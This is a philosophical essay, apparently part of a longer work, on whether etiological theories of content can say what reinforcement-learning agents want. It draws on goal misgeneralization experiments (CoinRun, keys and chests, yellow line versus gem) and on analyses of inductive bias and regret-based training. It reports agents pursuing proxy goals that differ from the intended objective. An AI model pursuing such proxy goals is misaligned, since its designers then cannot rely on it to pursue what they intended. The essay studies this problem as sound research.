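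Two of Shea's examples support different conclusions about the CoinRun agent's task function. When a monkey reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to stabilize the behaviour, but only getting the grape does so directly. By that reasoning, the CoinRun agent's task function is to touch the coin. Shea also describes a simple robot that moves along a line and stops at a location, T, where there is a power source. If recharging at T fixes the robot's disposition to go there, Shea says, getting to T has become its function. T corresponds to the end of the level and the power source to the coin, so by this reasoning the CoinRun agent's function could be to reach the end. Shea doesn't consider what would happen if somebody moved the power source.

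The monkey example seems the better guide, since Shea uses it to show which step in a chain counts. Shea also denies that a state must respond to what it represents. If a frog's cell fired at patches of light on the ground, and prey usually landed there a moment later, the cell would still represent the location of prey. A steering state that responds only to the level's layout could therefore represent the coin, and the kimu, if they are simple enough, represent the direction free of snorf.

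| Theory | What the steering state represents | Predicted behaviour with a displaced coin | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The coin | Goes to the coin | Mostly runs past it, in error |
| Neander | What the network responded to, probably the way right | Keeps going right | Mostly keeps going right, as predicted |
| Artiga | The coin, the end, or a coin at the end, depending on what explains past success | Goes to the coin, goes to the end, or no clear prediction | Mostly goes to the end |
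| Shea | The coin, going by the monkey; perhaps the end, going by the robot | Goes to the coin, or perhaps to the end | Mostly goes to the end |

### What the designer intended

It may seem simpler to define the network's goal as whatever its designers had in mind, and Shea allows that deliberate design can create task functions without any history of stabilization. For example, an engineer could build a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up, behavior that no feedback process would preserve. But such a function depends on the designer's mental states, so Shea sets it aside when explaining where content originally comes from.

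Design and feedback can also conflict. Suppose an engineer wants a CoinRun agent to collect coins, but a coding error rewards it for reaching the right-hand end instead. As long as the coin is always at the end during training, the error makes no difference to the finished network. The agent's function is to get the coin if we go by the engineer's intention, but to reach the end if we go by what produced the reward. The designers' intention isn't always obvious, either. Langosco and colleagues call the coin the intended objective, but they arranged the training levels to show how an agent can end up pursuing something else.

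Sometimes, though, we have only the designer's intention to go on. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it was then put in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, not counting cases where it had to cross the line to get there. We could apply the counterfactual test by asking whether a yellow gem would have earned a reward in training. But a rule that rewards reaching a yellow line doesn't settle whether the colour or the shape mattered when an object has only one of them. Langosco and colleagues count the result as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines. The causal history doesn't settle the question here, but the designer's wishes could, even if they had no effect on the network.

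### A dilemma for the etiological theorist

One option for the etiological theorist is to let content follow what the reward depended on, as Millikan does. The agent then determinately wants the coin, but it doesn't act on this desire when the coin is elsewhere. The theorist has to call this behaviour an error, like a damaged heart's failure to pump. But the CoinRun agent still plays skilfully, and it makes the same "error" in most of the new levels.

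A defender could make this more plausible by supposing that the agent wants the coin but falsely believes that coins are always at the right-hand end. This predicts that the agent will run right, but the prediction depends on the added belief, and we could make almost any desire fit the agent's behavior by adding a suitable belief. The agent also runs past coins in plain view. When it can pass through the end wall, it leaves the place where the coin had always been, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the coin is there.

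The other option is to let content depend on what the mechanism responds to, as Neander does. The content then fits the behaviour, but the rewards did not determine it, because a network that responded to the coin would have received the same rewards. Neander's theory is still etiological, since it bases content on which responses selection preserved. But selection can only preserve responses that the mechanism already has, so what the mechanism could detect determines the content.

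### Keys and chests

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues makes it harder to single out the real source of reward than in CoinRun, where one can still feel that it was the coin and that the end of the level was incidental. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up a key by reaching it, and it opens a chest by reaching it with a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest brings a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio.

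In the test mazes, the agent detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The detours delayed the last chest, which lowered the agent's discounted reward. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its behaviour as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were an easier target to learn because the agent came across them more often than it received rewards.

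Keys were no side effect, since without one the agent could not have opened anything. If a maze has K keys and H chests, the number of chests that the agent can open is

min(K, H)

In a training maze with 3 keys and 6 chests, the network can open only 3 chests. One more key would let it open a fourth, while one more chest would make no difference, so a counterfactual test on the contents of the training mazes favours keys. A test on the reward rule favours chests, because a key with no chest to open earns no reward. In a test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, the last 3 keys are useless.

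Etiological theories can agree on all the causes in this case and still disagree about what the agent wants. Papineau prefers the most immediate effect, which seems to favour keys, while Shea prefers the step that directly stabilizes the behaviour, which favours chests. The original problem also arises for the natural answer, that the agent wants keys only as a means to opening chests, because training doesn't distinguish this from wanting keys for their own sake. An agent that wanted keys only as a means would stop collecting them once it had enough, but there were never enough keys in training, so both kinds of agent had reason to pick up every key.

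### What each update strengthened

So far, "history" has meant facts about rewards and about what was in the levels. A training history also includes every change to the network's weights, and these changes do treat co-rewarded features differently. In *policy-gradient* methods, the family to which Proximal Policy Optimization belongs, the basic rule for changing a weight w after the network takes action a in situation s is

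Δw = αA × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂w

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave the action, A measures how much better things went than expected, and α sets the size of the step. The last factor is the rate at which the log of that probability rises as w increases. If things went better than expected, the rule makes the action more likely next time.

Consider the last layer of a network, where each action gets a score and a higher score makes the action more likely. The score is a weighted sum of the activities of the *features* that the earlier layers compute. For the weight that connects feature i to the chosen action, the rule becomes

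Δwᵢ = αA(1 − p)xᵢ

where p is the probability that the action had and xᵢ is how active the feature was. Everything on the right except xᵢ is the same for all the features. Reward therefore strengthens each feature's connection to the action in proportion to how active that feature was at the time.

Suppose that one feature has an activity of 1 when there is open ground on the right, and another has an activity of 0.2 when there is a coin on the right. Both weights start at zero. The agent moves right and is rewarded, and αA(1 − p) comes to 0.5. The weight from the open-ground feature rises by 0.5 and the weight from the coin feature by 0.1. The next time both features are active, the first adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the score for moving right and the second adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The coin feature contributes about 4% of the total, and this share stays the same after any number of such updates.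 In the earlier toy model, this would correspond to a weight of about 0.04 on the coin and 0.96 on the end. If the two activities were swapped, the same rewards would make the coin feature's share about 96%.

In real training, the exact proportions need not hold, because Proximal Policy Optimization limits how far the policy can move in one round and many training programs rescale the change to each weight. The earlier layers also change, and a feature that already has a strong connection to an action tends to change more itself, which can add to an early advantage. But if a feature is inactive, its xᵢ is zero, so reward does not change its connection to the action.

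This gives the etiological theorist a history that is finer than correlation, and it resembles Dretske's story about the bird that learns to peck at red pellets. But which connections the rewards strengthened, and by how much, depended on what the network was already computing when the rewards arrived, not on whether the program was rewarding the coin or the right-hand end. An engineer who wanted to use this history to predict where the agent will go would need a record of how active each feature was at each step, as well as the levels and the rewards.

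## The reply that the content really is indeterminate

An etiological theorist could also accept that there is no fact about whether the CoinRun agent wanted the coin or the right-hand end, and hold that this is not a problem for the theory. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, defends such a view, which he calls *indeterminacy realism*, for simple states like the one that triggers the frog's snap. On this view, some representations really lack a unique content, so a theory that fails to give them one may be describing them correctly.

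### A limited set of candidates

Bergman compares this indeterminacy with vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but "bald" is still a useful word, because it clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. He contrasts vagueness with a problem Saul Kripke raised about rules. If using a word correctly only meant going on as before, any future use would be correct, since every new use resembles the old ones in some respect. That kind of indeterminacy would make meaning impossible. Bergman thinks etiological theories lead only to a milder kind, because a candidate content has to help explain past success. The frog's state could represent flies, food or small, dark, moving things, but it couldn't represent airgun pellets, because pellets never fed a frog.

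For the CoinRun agent, the candidate goals are touching the coin, moving right and perhaps reaching the right-hand end. A goal of reaching the coin in the 100,000 training levels and standing still in all others is harder to exclude, because it fits every rewarded run. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, considers similar candidates, such as "an insect before a certain date or a pellet after it". He excludes them by distinguishing natural from artificial resemblance, a distinction he leaves unanalysed because it is also needed for many other philosophical problems. But to predict what a network will do, we need to know which resemblances it responds to, and we can't learn that from the distinction.

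The earlier toy model shows how much this view can predict. Its candidates were all the agents whose weights for the coin and the end add up to 1, so at least one weight is 0.5 or more. Standing still is worth 0, so if we ignore distance, every candidate would rather go to a displaced coin or to the end. The view therefore rules out standing still, but it doesn't predict which of the other two behaviours we will see. The CoinRun agents mostly did one of them, but agents that always went for the coin would have fitted the prediction equally well. The prediction also depends on a complete list of candidates. When the agents could pass through the end wall, they kept running, which makes sense only if the list includes agents that value moving right.

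Bergman also argues that indeterminacy realism is true as well as harmless. Philosophers such as Millikan and Neander disagree even about which content a correct theory should give the frog's state. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the state has several contents with different explanatory uses, and that each side has identified one of them. The disagreement is fairly weak evidence for this view, since philosophers also disagree about questions that have a single correct answer.

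### Two criteria of adequacy

In his later paper, Bergman calls the set of contents that a theory assigns to a representation its *indeterminacy profile*. He proposes two criteria for judging a theory that assigns more than one content.

The first is *theoretical adequacy*, which requires the theory to account for what we expect content to do. Bergman lists three roles:

- **Normativity:** content sets a standard that a representation can fail to meet.
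- **Rationalization:** behaviour makes sense in the light of the content.
- **Indication:** a representation carries information about the condition it represents.

He argues that several contents can fill these roles together. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its state is correct about there being a speck and incorrect about there being an insect, so a state can be correct in some respects but not others, and to a greater or lesser degree. The insect content better explains why the frog snaps, but the state is a more reliable sign of a speck. Listing both contents therefore tells us more than choosing one. This works only because the candidates are complementary, since a state could not indicate both that an insect was present and that none was.

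The second criterion is *extensional adequacy*, which requires the theory to account for the contents that people ascribe before they have a theory. A theory that gives the frog's state several contents can explain why observers disagree about its content, since each may have noticed a different one. Bergman explains why they usually ascribe only one by borrowing Frances Egan's idea that such ascriptions are practical tools, chosen to suit what a researcher is studying. His basic version of the theory also counts the image on the frog's retina as a candidate, which hardly anyone finds plausible, and he leaves this difficulty unresolved.

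The CoinRun agent's candidate goals are complementary in training, where jumping over a pit makes sense whether the agent wants the coin or the end of the level. They are less complementary once the coin has moved. We can still say an agent that runs past the coin succeeds in one respect and fails in another, but running past makes sense only if it wants to reach the end or keep moving right. A single action can't always satisfy two desires, even though two descriptions of a speck can both be true. If touching the coin ends the level, the agent has to miss either the coin or the end. Bergman's defence doesn't address this problem, because his examples are states that describe the world and he explicitly sets desires aside.

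Bergman's later paper also gives up much of the analogy with vagueness. A content either belongs to an indeterminacy profile or doesn't, but "tall" has no sharp boundary even between acceptable and unacceptable ways of making it precise. He concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, though he thinks the case for indeterminacy realism can be made without the analogy. Vague words still show that a word can be useful without a precise meaning, but they are no longer an undisputed example of representations with several contents.

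### Why beliefs might escape

Most philosophers think human beliefs have determinate contents, so indeterminacy realism would be hard to accept if it implied that the contents of beliefs are indeterminate too. Bergman argues that it need not imply this, because beliefs are involved in so much inference. He imagines a frog that learns not to react to a speck that follows the pop of an airgun, because pellets are unpleasant to swallow. If the frog's state represented specks, learning would have made the frog worse at representing, since it would now fail to register a speck in front of it. Bergman finds it more natural to say that the state represented flies or food all along and that the frog got better at recognizing them. He also reports Peter Schulte's suggestion that the state's content might instead change as the frog learns.

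A belief can also lead to many kinds of behaviour. Someone who believes it is raining may take an umbrella, stay indoors or put out a bucket, depending on what else they believe and want, so no single behaviour can supply the belief's content. It really is raining in all the cases where the belief is used successfully, and Bergman takes this shared condition to be the content. He admits the argument is somewhat impressionistic.

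The argument may not extend to desires. In a related argument, Papineau held that a belief's content is the condition that would ensure that whatever desires it combines with are satisfied. But this requires desires to have determinate contents already, and Bergman doubts that Papineau showed they do. *Naturalizing the content of desire* (Schulte 2019) argues that the standard approach to the content of desires is deeply problematic and proposes another that gives basic desires determinate contents. If Schulte is right, we may not need to accept that the contents of desires are indeterminate.

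The CoinRun agent seems closer to the ordinary frog than to a person with beliefs. Butlin describes a similar system, DQN, which learned to play Atari games by Q-learning and chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Nothing in this process obviously separates a belief about where something is from a desire to get it. The systems that Butlin credits with acting for reasons search ahead with a model of their environment. They have more structure, because they can use one prediction in many plans.

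But additional structure would not by itself determine whether the content is the coin or the end. Bergman's method looks for what all the successful uses of a state have in common. Suppose an agent used its steering state in a hundred different plans, and each succeeded by taking the agent to a coin at the right-hand end. The successes would have both the coin and the end in common. For an etiological theory, the variety would help only if some of the plans had led to one without the other.

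### Explaining success without predicting behaviour

A theorist who accepts indeterminacy can add that content is not meant to predict behaviour in new conditions. Shea says that representing explains success and misrepresenting explains failure. Bergman similarly holds that ascribing a content places a state under a pattern that led to success in the past. We can use the ascription to explain or predict success if conditions are close enough to past ones. The CoinRun agent earned its rewards in training because its steering state took it to the coin. Moving the coin changes the conditions that explanation relied on, so on this view the theory need not predict what the agent will do next.

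Bergman discusses a case in which past success gives no guidance at all. A frog sees a speck moving so fast that its tongue could never catch it. Several rules for interpreting the frog's state give the same result for every speck its ancestors caught but different results for this one. No response to this speck could succeed, so success can't favour any one of the rules. Bergman takes the problem from Manolo Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Productivity* (2011), which argues that a theory of human thought must account for our ability to think indefinitely many thoughts, and that a theory of simple innate states does not. The displaced coin is a less extreme case, because the agent could reach it and the training program would have rewarded the agent for doing so.

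Even if a theory is entitled to make no prediction here, desire ascriptions are much less useful without one. If we know that a colleague wants coffee, we expect her to look for another café when her usual one is closed. If knowing her desire let us predict only what she does when the usual café is open, a record of her past visits would serve just as well. Similarly, an engineer can use a network's previous runs to predict what it will do in familiar levels, without asking what it wants. A desire ascription limited to training conditions is therefore available only where the engineer needs it least, though it may still explain why the network succeeded in training.

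Explaining success may also not be enough for cognitive science. Shea (2022) reports Robert Rupert's objection that Shea takes too narrow a view of what the cognitive sciences explain. *Representation and unexploited content* argues that a representation can have content that the system containing it cannot yet exploit, and that etiological theories of this kind cannot allow for such content. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013) recommends studying content through information-processing models that predict successfully. This makes prediction part of the reason for taking the models seriously, though it doesn't require each content ascription to predict behaviour in new conditions.

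### What future learning would correct

*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) ties a representation's content to what the system would learn in new conditions. The theory concerns systems that predict their own future inputs, notice their errors and revise their representations. On this account, a representation's content in a given environment is the property that learning, if it revised the representation, would be systematically likely to make it track better.

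For example, Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities don't show that she had a concept of cats alone. But she would predictably learn the difference, as most children do. Buckner therefore says that her concept already meant *cat* and that she was mistaken to call the tiger a kitty.

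He illustrates the learning process with Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a network that predicts its next input using a middle layer with fewer units than there are inputs. Prediction errors make the layer's representations of two patterns more distinct if the patterns lead to different outcomes, while the shortage of units pushes the representations together if the outcomes are the same. Nothing has to specify in advance what the representations will track. If the system classifies a decoy as a duck, it predicts quacking and feathers, and their absence is enough to reveal an error.

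Buckner uses his theory to make predictions about new conditions. In an experiment he ran with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber, ravens learned to look through a peephole and steal food that an experimenter had hidden. Later, the ravens hid their own food while a peephole was open and a recording of raven sounds played next door. They guarded the food as if another raven were watching, although they could see no other bird. Buckner argues that the researchers could predict this by supposing that ravens represent *seeing*, not just the direction of another bird's gaze. He acknowledges that some sceptics are unconvinced.

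Applying the theory to CoinRun requires extending it from what representations track to what a network desires. It also requires extending the theory to systems that need an outside signal of the right answer. Buckner sets these systems aside because whoever supplies the signal has already done the work that a theory of content should explain. The CoinRun agent's critic compares its estimates of future reward with what happens, which resembles the error correction he has in mind, but the reward itself comes from the training program.

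### Learning agents and frozen ones

Suppose the agent keeps learning after the coin has moved, and the program still rewards only the coin. As in the earlier Q-learning example, each update moves an estimate halfway towards its target. The agent starts by expecting 10 from the right-hand end and 0 from a coin in the middle. The first time it reaches an empty end, it gets nothing, and its estimate for the end falls to 5. The first time it runs into a coin, its estimate for the coin rises to 5. After one more visit to each, the estimates are 2.5 for the end and 7.5 for the coin. Learning is moving the agent towards the coin, so on the extended theory it wanted the coin.

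On this theory, what the agent wants depends on its environment. If the program started rewarding the right-hand end instead of the coin, learning would keep the agent heading there, and the agent would count as wanting the end. Two identical networks could therefore have different desires if their future trainers will reward different things. If the coin stayed at the end, learning would never separate the two features. Buckner quotes William James's suggestion that if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold, we would probably not tell coldness from wetness.

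Correcting an old desire is also hard to distinguish from creating a new one. Butlin notes that DQN loses its ability to play one Atari game when trained on another. We wouldn't conclude that DQN had wanted points in the second game all along. Buckner allows that an unlikely series of revisions can change a representation's content, but DQN's change is entirely predictable. He also requires that a representation already be close enough to what it will end up tracking for learning to move it there. The CoinRun agent's slight attraction to coins may meet that requirement, though Buckner's theory gives no measure of closeness for goals.

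The theory therefore supports the prediction that an agent that keeps learning will come to seek out displaced coins, if the program keeps rewarding it for touching coins and it touches displaced ones often enough to learn from them. The 2% experiment by Langosco and colleagues makes this plausible, but the agents in it met displaced coins during their original training, so it doesn't show how quickly an agent already used to running right would change.

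A network with frozen weights cannot learn from its mistakes. Buckner says that a frog that will snap at pellets forever lacks forward-looking content, though it may have some simpler kind. A frozen agent that will always run past coins seems to be in the same position, so the theory makes no prediction about it. Asking what the agent would do if its training resumed would tell us about a network with different weights. The theory also doesn't predict what an agent that can still learn will do on its first run after the coin moves, because the agent behaves exactly like a frozen copy of itself until its first update.

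## Inductive biases as what decides between rewarded features

The CoinRun agents learned to head right in training run after training run, although the rewards were equally consistent with seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues attribute outcomes like this mostly to *inductive bias*, the tendency of the architecture, starting weights and learning algorithm to favour one solution among those that fit the training data equally well. They argue that proxy goals are common in complex environments, so whether a network learns one depends mainly on its biases. They expect networks to learn proxies that rely on simpler features than the intended goal, or that occur more often than the reward. They compare this to people, who tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they leave, although evolution selected for descendants.

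In the toy model, the rewards required only that a + b = 1, which leaves a line of possible agents. A learning algorithm will stop at one point on that line, and we can work out which one if we know enough about the algorithm and the network.

### From learning speed to preference

Suppose the network already computes a coin feature and an end feature. The coin feature has an activity of 1 when the agent reaches the coin, and the end feature has an activity of s when it reaches the right-hand end. Call these activities the features' *scales*. The network multiplies the features by weights u and v, which both start at zero, so that a = u and b = sv. At the end of a successful run, the network values the outcome at

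V = u + sv

Training pushes V towards the reward of 1. A simple way to do this is gradient ascent on −½(1 − V)², which is highest when V = 1. With a step size of η, each update changes the weights by

Δu = η(1 − V)

Δv = ηs(1 − V)

The weight on the end feature therefore moves s times as fast as the weight on the coin feature. Since b is that weight multiplied by s, b grows s² times as fast as a. The factor (1 − V) is the same for both, so b equals s²a after every update. The updates shrink to nothing as a + b approaches 1, which gives

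a = 1 / (1 + s²)

b = s² / (1 + s²)

With s = 3, the agent ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. If η is 0.05, the first three updates take a to 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875, and b to 0.45, 0.675 and 0.7875. In the earlier example, where the two features had activities of 1 and 0.2, s was 5, so the same rule gave the coin a share of about 4%.

A much smaller difference in scale would still send the agent past the coin. When the coin was 200 steps nearer than the end, the agent preferred the coin only if a was more than about 0.82 times b. By this formula, a equals b divided by s², so the agent chooses the end whenever s is above about 1.1. A slight difference in learning speed could therefore produce the same choice in level after level.

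Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, derive a general version for agents that learn to reach objects with several features. In their model, the probability that the agent goes for an object rises with the object's value, and a bonus for randomness stops that value from growing without limit. Gradient ascent moves the weights to the point nearest to where they started at which the goal has its final value. If that value is 1, the scales are 1 and 3, and the weights start at zero, this point is u = 0.1 and v = 0.3, which again makes a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

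This answer assumes that the two contributions add, the scales stay fixed during training, both weights start at zero, and the program takes plain gradient steps. Changing these assumptions can change the result even when the rewards stay the same. If earlier training had left the agent with a = 0.5 and b = 0, the remaining 0.5 would divide in the ratio 1 to 9, giving a = 0.55 and b = 0.45, and the agent would slightly prefer the coin. If both weights started at zero but the program rescaled the steps so that they moved by the same amount, as some common learning algorithms roughly do, both weights would stop at 0.25, giving a = 0.25 and b = 0.75. The scale of 3 is only an illustration, since Langosco and colleagues did not measure the scales of the features in CoinRun.

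### What makes one feature faster to learn

Research on image classifiers gives some idea of where unequal speeds come from. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) starts from cases in which networks relied on one of two equally predictive features, or even on the less predictive one. It introduces the term *availability* for the factors that make a network use a feature more than its predictive value alone would lead us to expect. The experimenters varied availability and predictive value separately, and found that changing availability could shift which features the networks relied on. Such an experiment is stronger evidence than an explanation devised after seeing which feature a network used.

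Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, connect availability to a quantity that one can calculate. They use the *neural tangent kernel*, which records how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Mathematically, the kernel breaks down into separate patterns across the examples, each with a number λ, called its eigenvalue. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the share of the error that remains along a pattern after time t is

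e^(−ηλt)

When a pattern with eigenvalue λ = 1 still has 61% of its error left, a pattern with λ = 9 has about 1% left. In one test, the network sorted handwritten digits into low and high, and a small patch appeared in the corner of 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues concentrated on the patch. In photographs of birds, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues concentrated on the background.

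The training data partly determine which patterns have large eigenvalues. Lim and colleagues analyse a linear network whose training examples fall into clusters. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the size of the weight that the trained network gives to a cluster's direction is

w = πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average spread of examples around their centres. If m and σ² are both 1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31, while one with 5% gets 0.05. An etiological theorist could fairly say that this difference comes from history, because it reflects how often the network met each kind of example. But a network with a different kernel could respond differently to the same frequencies. "Bias" and "history" are therefore not two separate causes whose shares we can simply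 add up.

These results come from networks trained on labelled examples, where the training set doesn't depend on what the network does. In reinforcement learning, an agent that starts to favour the right-hand end changes which situations it meets next, which could strengthen or weaken an early advantage.

### The yellow line and the colour channels

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line placed at random in a maze, so it could not succeed by learning to go to a fixed position. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent usually chose the gem (89% of the time, n = 102). This looks like a clear example of a bias, and one might conclude that such networks prefer colour to shape and that this agent's goal was to reach yellow objects.

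Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this result by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them on over 10 million episodes. They first found that the original test shrank each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent received it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. So some of the agent's preference for the gem may have come from not seeing the line.

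They built a simpler version without this flaw, using 5-by-5 mazes with no dead ends, pure colours and objects that stayed visible. This cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the levels it trained on. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 levels. Trained agents reached an object in 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so the experimenters could tell a change of preference from a loss of skill. Because an agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, the experimenters counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

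Most of the agents again strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem, which an agent that wanted yellow things would have no reason to do.

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose lies in how the picture reaches the network, which is as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is high in red and green and zero in blue. The agent could therefore learn to find a yellow line from the red grid alone, the green grid alone, or both. In the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, and a red line on a black background doesn't show up at all. Four simple hypotheses about what an agent learned then lead to different predictions:

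| What the agent learned to look for | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow things | Gem | Gem | No preference |
| Lines | Red line | Green line | No preference |
| The line as it appears in the red channel | Red line | Gem | Red line |
| The line as it appears in the green channel | Gem | Green line | Green line |

To test the idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, because the original background textures were uneven across the three colours. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both colour channels. The agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56). We would not expect this correlation if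 the agents had simply learned to pursue yellow objects.

So "wants yellow things" describes what most of the agents did in one test but gives wrong predictions in others. An agent that chose the gem over the red line may have been looking for something bright in the green channel, a property with no everyday name. The experiment also adds to the original objection, because the list of co-rewarded features must now include properties of the image encoding that an observer might never think of.

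But the channel explanation is incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which matches none of the rows in the table. Another 100 agents learned to find a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red channel. A yellow line looks the same as a red line in that channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem. About half chose the gem, which the researchers say they cannot explain.

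Differences between runs also limit how much inductive bias can explain. All 100 agents in each group had the same architecture, learning algorithm and reward rule, but they still came to prefer different things. When the experimenters trained 512 agents to find a white line, which shows up in all three channels, only one both played skilfully and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An engineer who knew everything about the procedure except the seed could at best have predicted how common each preference would be. The seed changed both the starting weights and the training levels, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

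### When training does separate the features

Another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that inductive biases do more than break ties. If they only broke ties, even a little evidence in the rewards should overrule them. The agents had to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, which the experimenters enlarged from size 1 to size 16. Once the region was larger than a single square, the cheese was often away from the corner, and the agent earned its reward only by reaching the cheese. Performance in mazes with the cheese anywhere improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the experimenters found somewhat surprising.

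This result is less surprising given how little reward the agent lost in training by following the proxy. An agent that heads for the upper right and looks for cheese only when it gets there will still find it. With a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 10 steps reduces the reward by about 1%, so training favored pursuing the cheese over the corner, but only slightly.

The three grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how strong such biases are. Ordinary training needed about 10% separating levels when the proxy was a corner and about 1% when it was a dish that usually had the cheese on it. This may mean that the agents preferred a corner over an object more strongly than they preferred one object over another. But the thresholds also depend on how much reward the proxy loses and how long training lasts, and longer training made the agents in the dish world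 slightly more robust.

The program that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use to select training levels looks for high *regret*, which they define as

regret = best possible return − the agent's return

*Minimax regret* training aims to minimize the agent's regret on the levels where that regret is highest, while ordinary training aims to maximize average return. Suppose an agent always goes to the corner, and so loses the full reward of 1 on the 1% of levels where the cheese is not there. Its average loss is 0.01, so ordinary training could produce this agent and still be within 0.02 of the best average return. Minimax training that gets within 0.02 of its optimum could not produce it, because the agent's regret on its worst levels is 1.

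Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general. They assume that the agent can see the whole level, so a single policy could be optimal on every level, with zero regret. If a policy's worst regret is at most ε, its average return is then within ε of the best possible on every mixture of the levels, however rare the separating levels were initially. The guarantee holds whatever the network's biases are, but it requires that training can reach the separating levels and that the reward is correct on them.

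In practice, the program works from a store of levels on which the agent's regret appears high. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, every version of the method taught agents to seek the cheese when 1% of the original levels separated it from the corner. The most advanced version, which edits stored levels and uses the best possible return on each one, worked in all three worlds even when such levels were extremely rare.

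Without that knowledge, the program has to estimate the best possible return from the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. In the world with keys and chests, an agent seldom scores well by luck on levels with few chests, so the program underestimated the agent's regret on those levels and chose the wrong levels. The version that edits levels then did worse than ordinary training.

### Simplicity and its languages

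People who say that biases decide between goals often mean a preference for simplicity, as Langosco and colleagues do when they suggest that a proxy may use simpler features. A standard way to make simplicity exact is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. This length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the difference in length between any two given languages never exceeds a fixed amount, but that this amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. One could even design a language in which a favoured hypothesis is written as "0".

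The yellow line shows that a feature that is simple to describe in English may not be simple for a network. In English, "yellow" is one word, while "high in the green channel" takes several. But for a program that receives three grids of numbers, checking one grid is simpler than checking that two are high and the third is low. Someone who assumed that the agent would learn the simplest feature, and measured simplicity in English, would have predicted the wrong feature. Predicting correctly requires knowing which features are simple *for that network*, which is the same kind of information as the scales in the derivation.

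Another danger is that naming a bias may only restate the result. If an agent chooses the gem, we can say that networks favour colour because pixels encode colour directly, while a network has to learn to recognize shapes. If it chooses the line, we can say that convolutional networks (a common design for processing images) favour shape, as earlier studies of image classifiers found. Brown and Young found that shape influenced most of their maze agents more than colour did. But if we could have explained either choice this way, the explanation gives us no reason to expect one over the other.

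### Predicting the favoured feature in advance

Brown and Young avoid this problem by estimating the biases on some agents and testing them on others. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then let them choose between pairs of other objects. They fitted the features' scales to these choices, along with parameters for how training on one feature affects the value of another. The model has 57 fitted parameters, which are the same for every agent.

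In one test, they fitted the model only to agents that had learned a single goal, then used it to predict the choices of agents that had learned two goals in sequence. The average error between the predicted and observed frequencies was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing that all outcomes were equally likely. Because the scales came from one set of agents and the predictions concerned another, merely naming a bias after seeing the results could not have produced these predictions.

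The method still requires an engineer to train similar agents and observe their choices before predicting those of a new one. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one family of mazes, and trained each agent with a single random seed. Given the yellow-line results, some of the remaining error may come from differences between seeds, which the model doesn't represent. Lim and colleagues offer a possible alternative, because an engineer can compute a network's kernel without first observing how the network generalizes. But they tested their measure of availability on datasets already well known for shortcuts, so they haven't yet shown that it can identify an unknown shortcut, which is harder.

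### Biases and the identity of a goal

We could predict perfectly where an agent will go and still not know what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a combination of a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, and many combinations produce the same one. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner, −p, which treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p with −R produces the same policy as p with R. An observer therefore cannot distinguish an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end and is good at getting what it wants from one that wants to avoid that end and is systematically bad at avoiding it.

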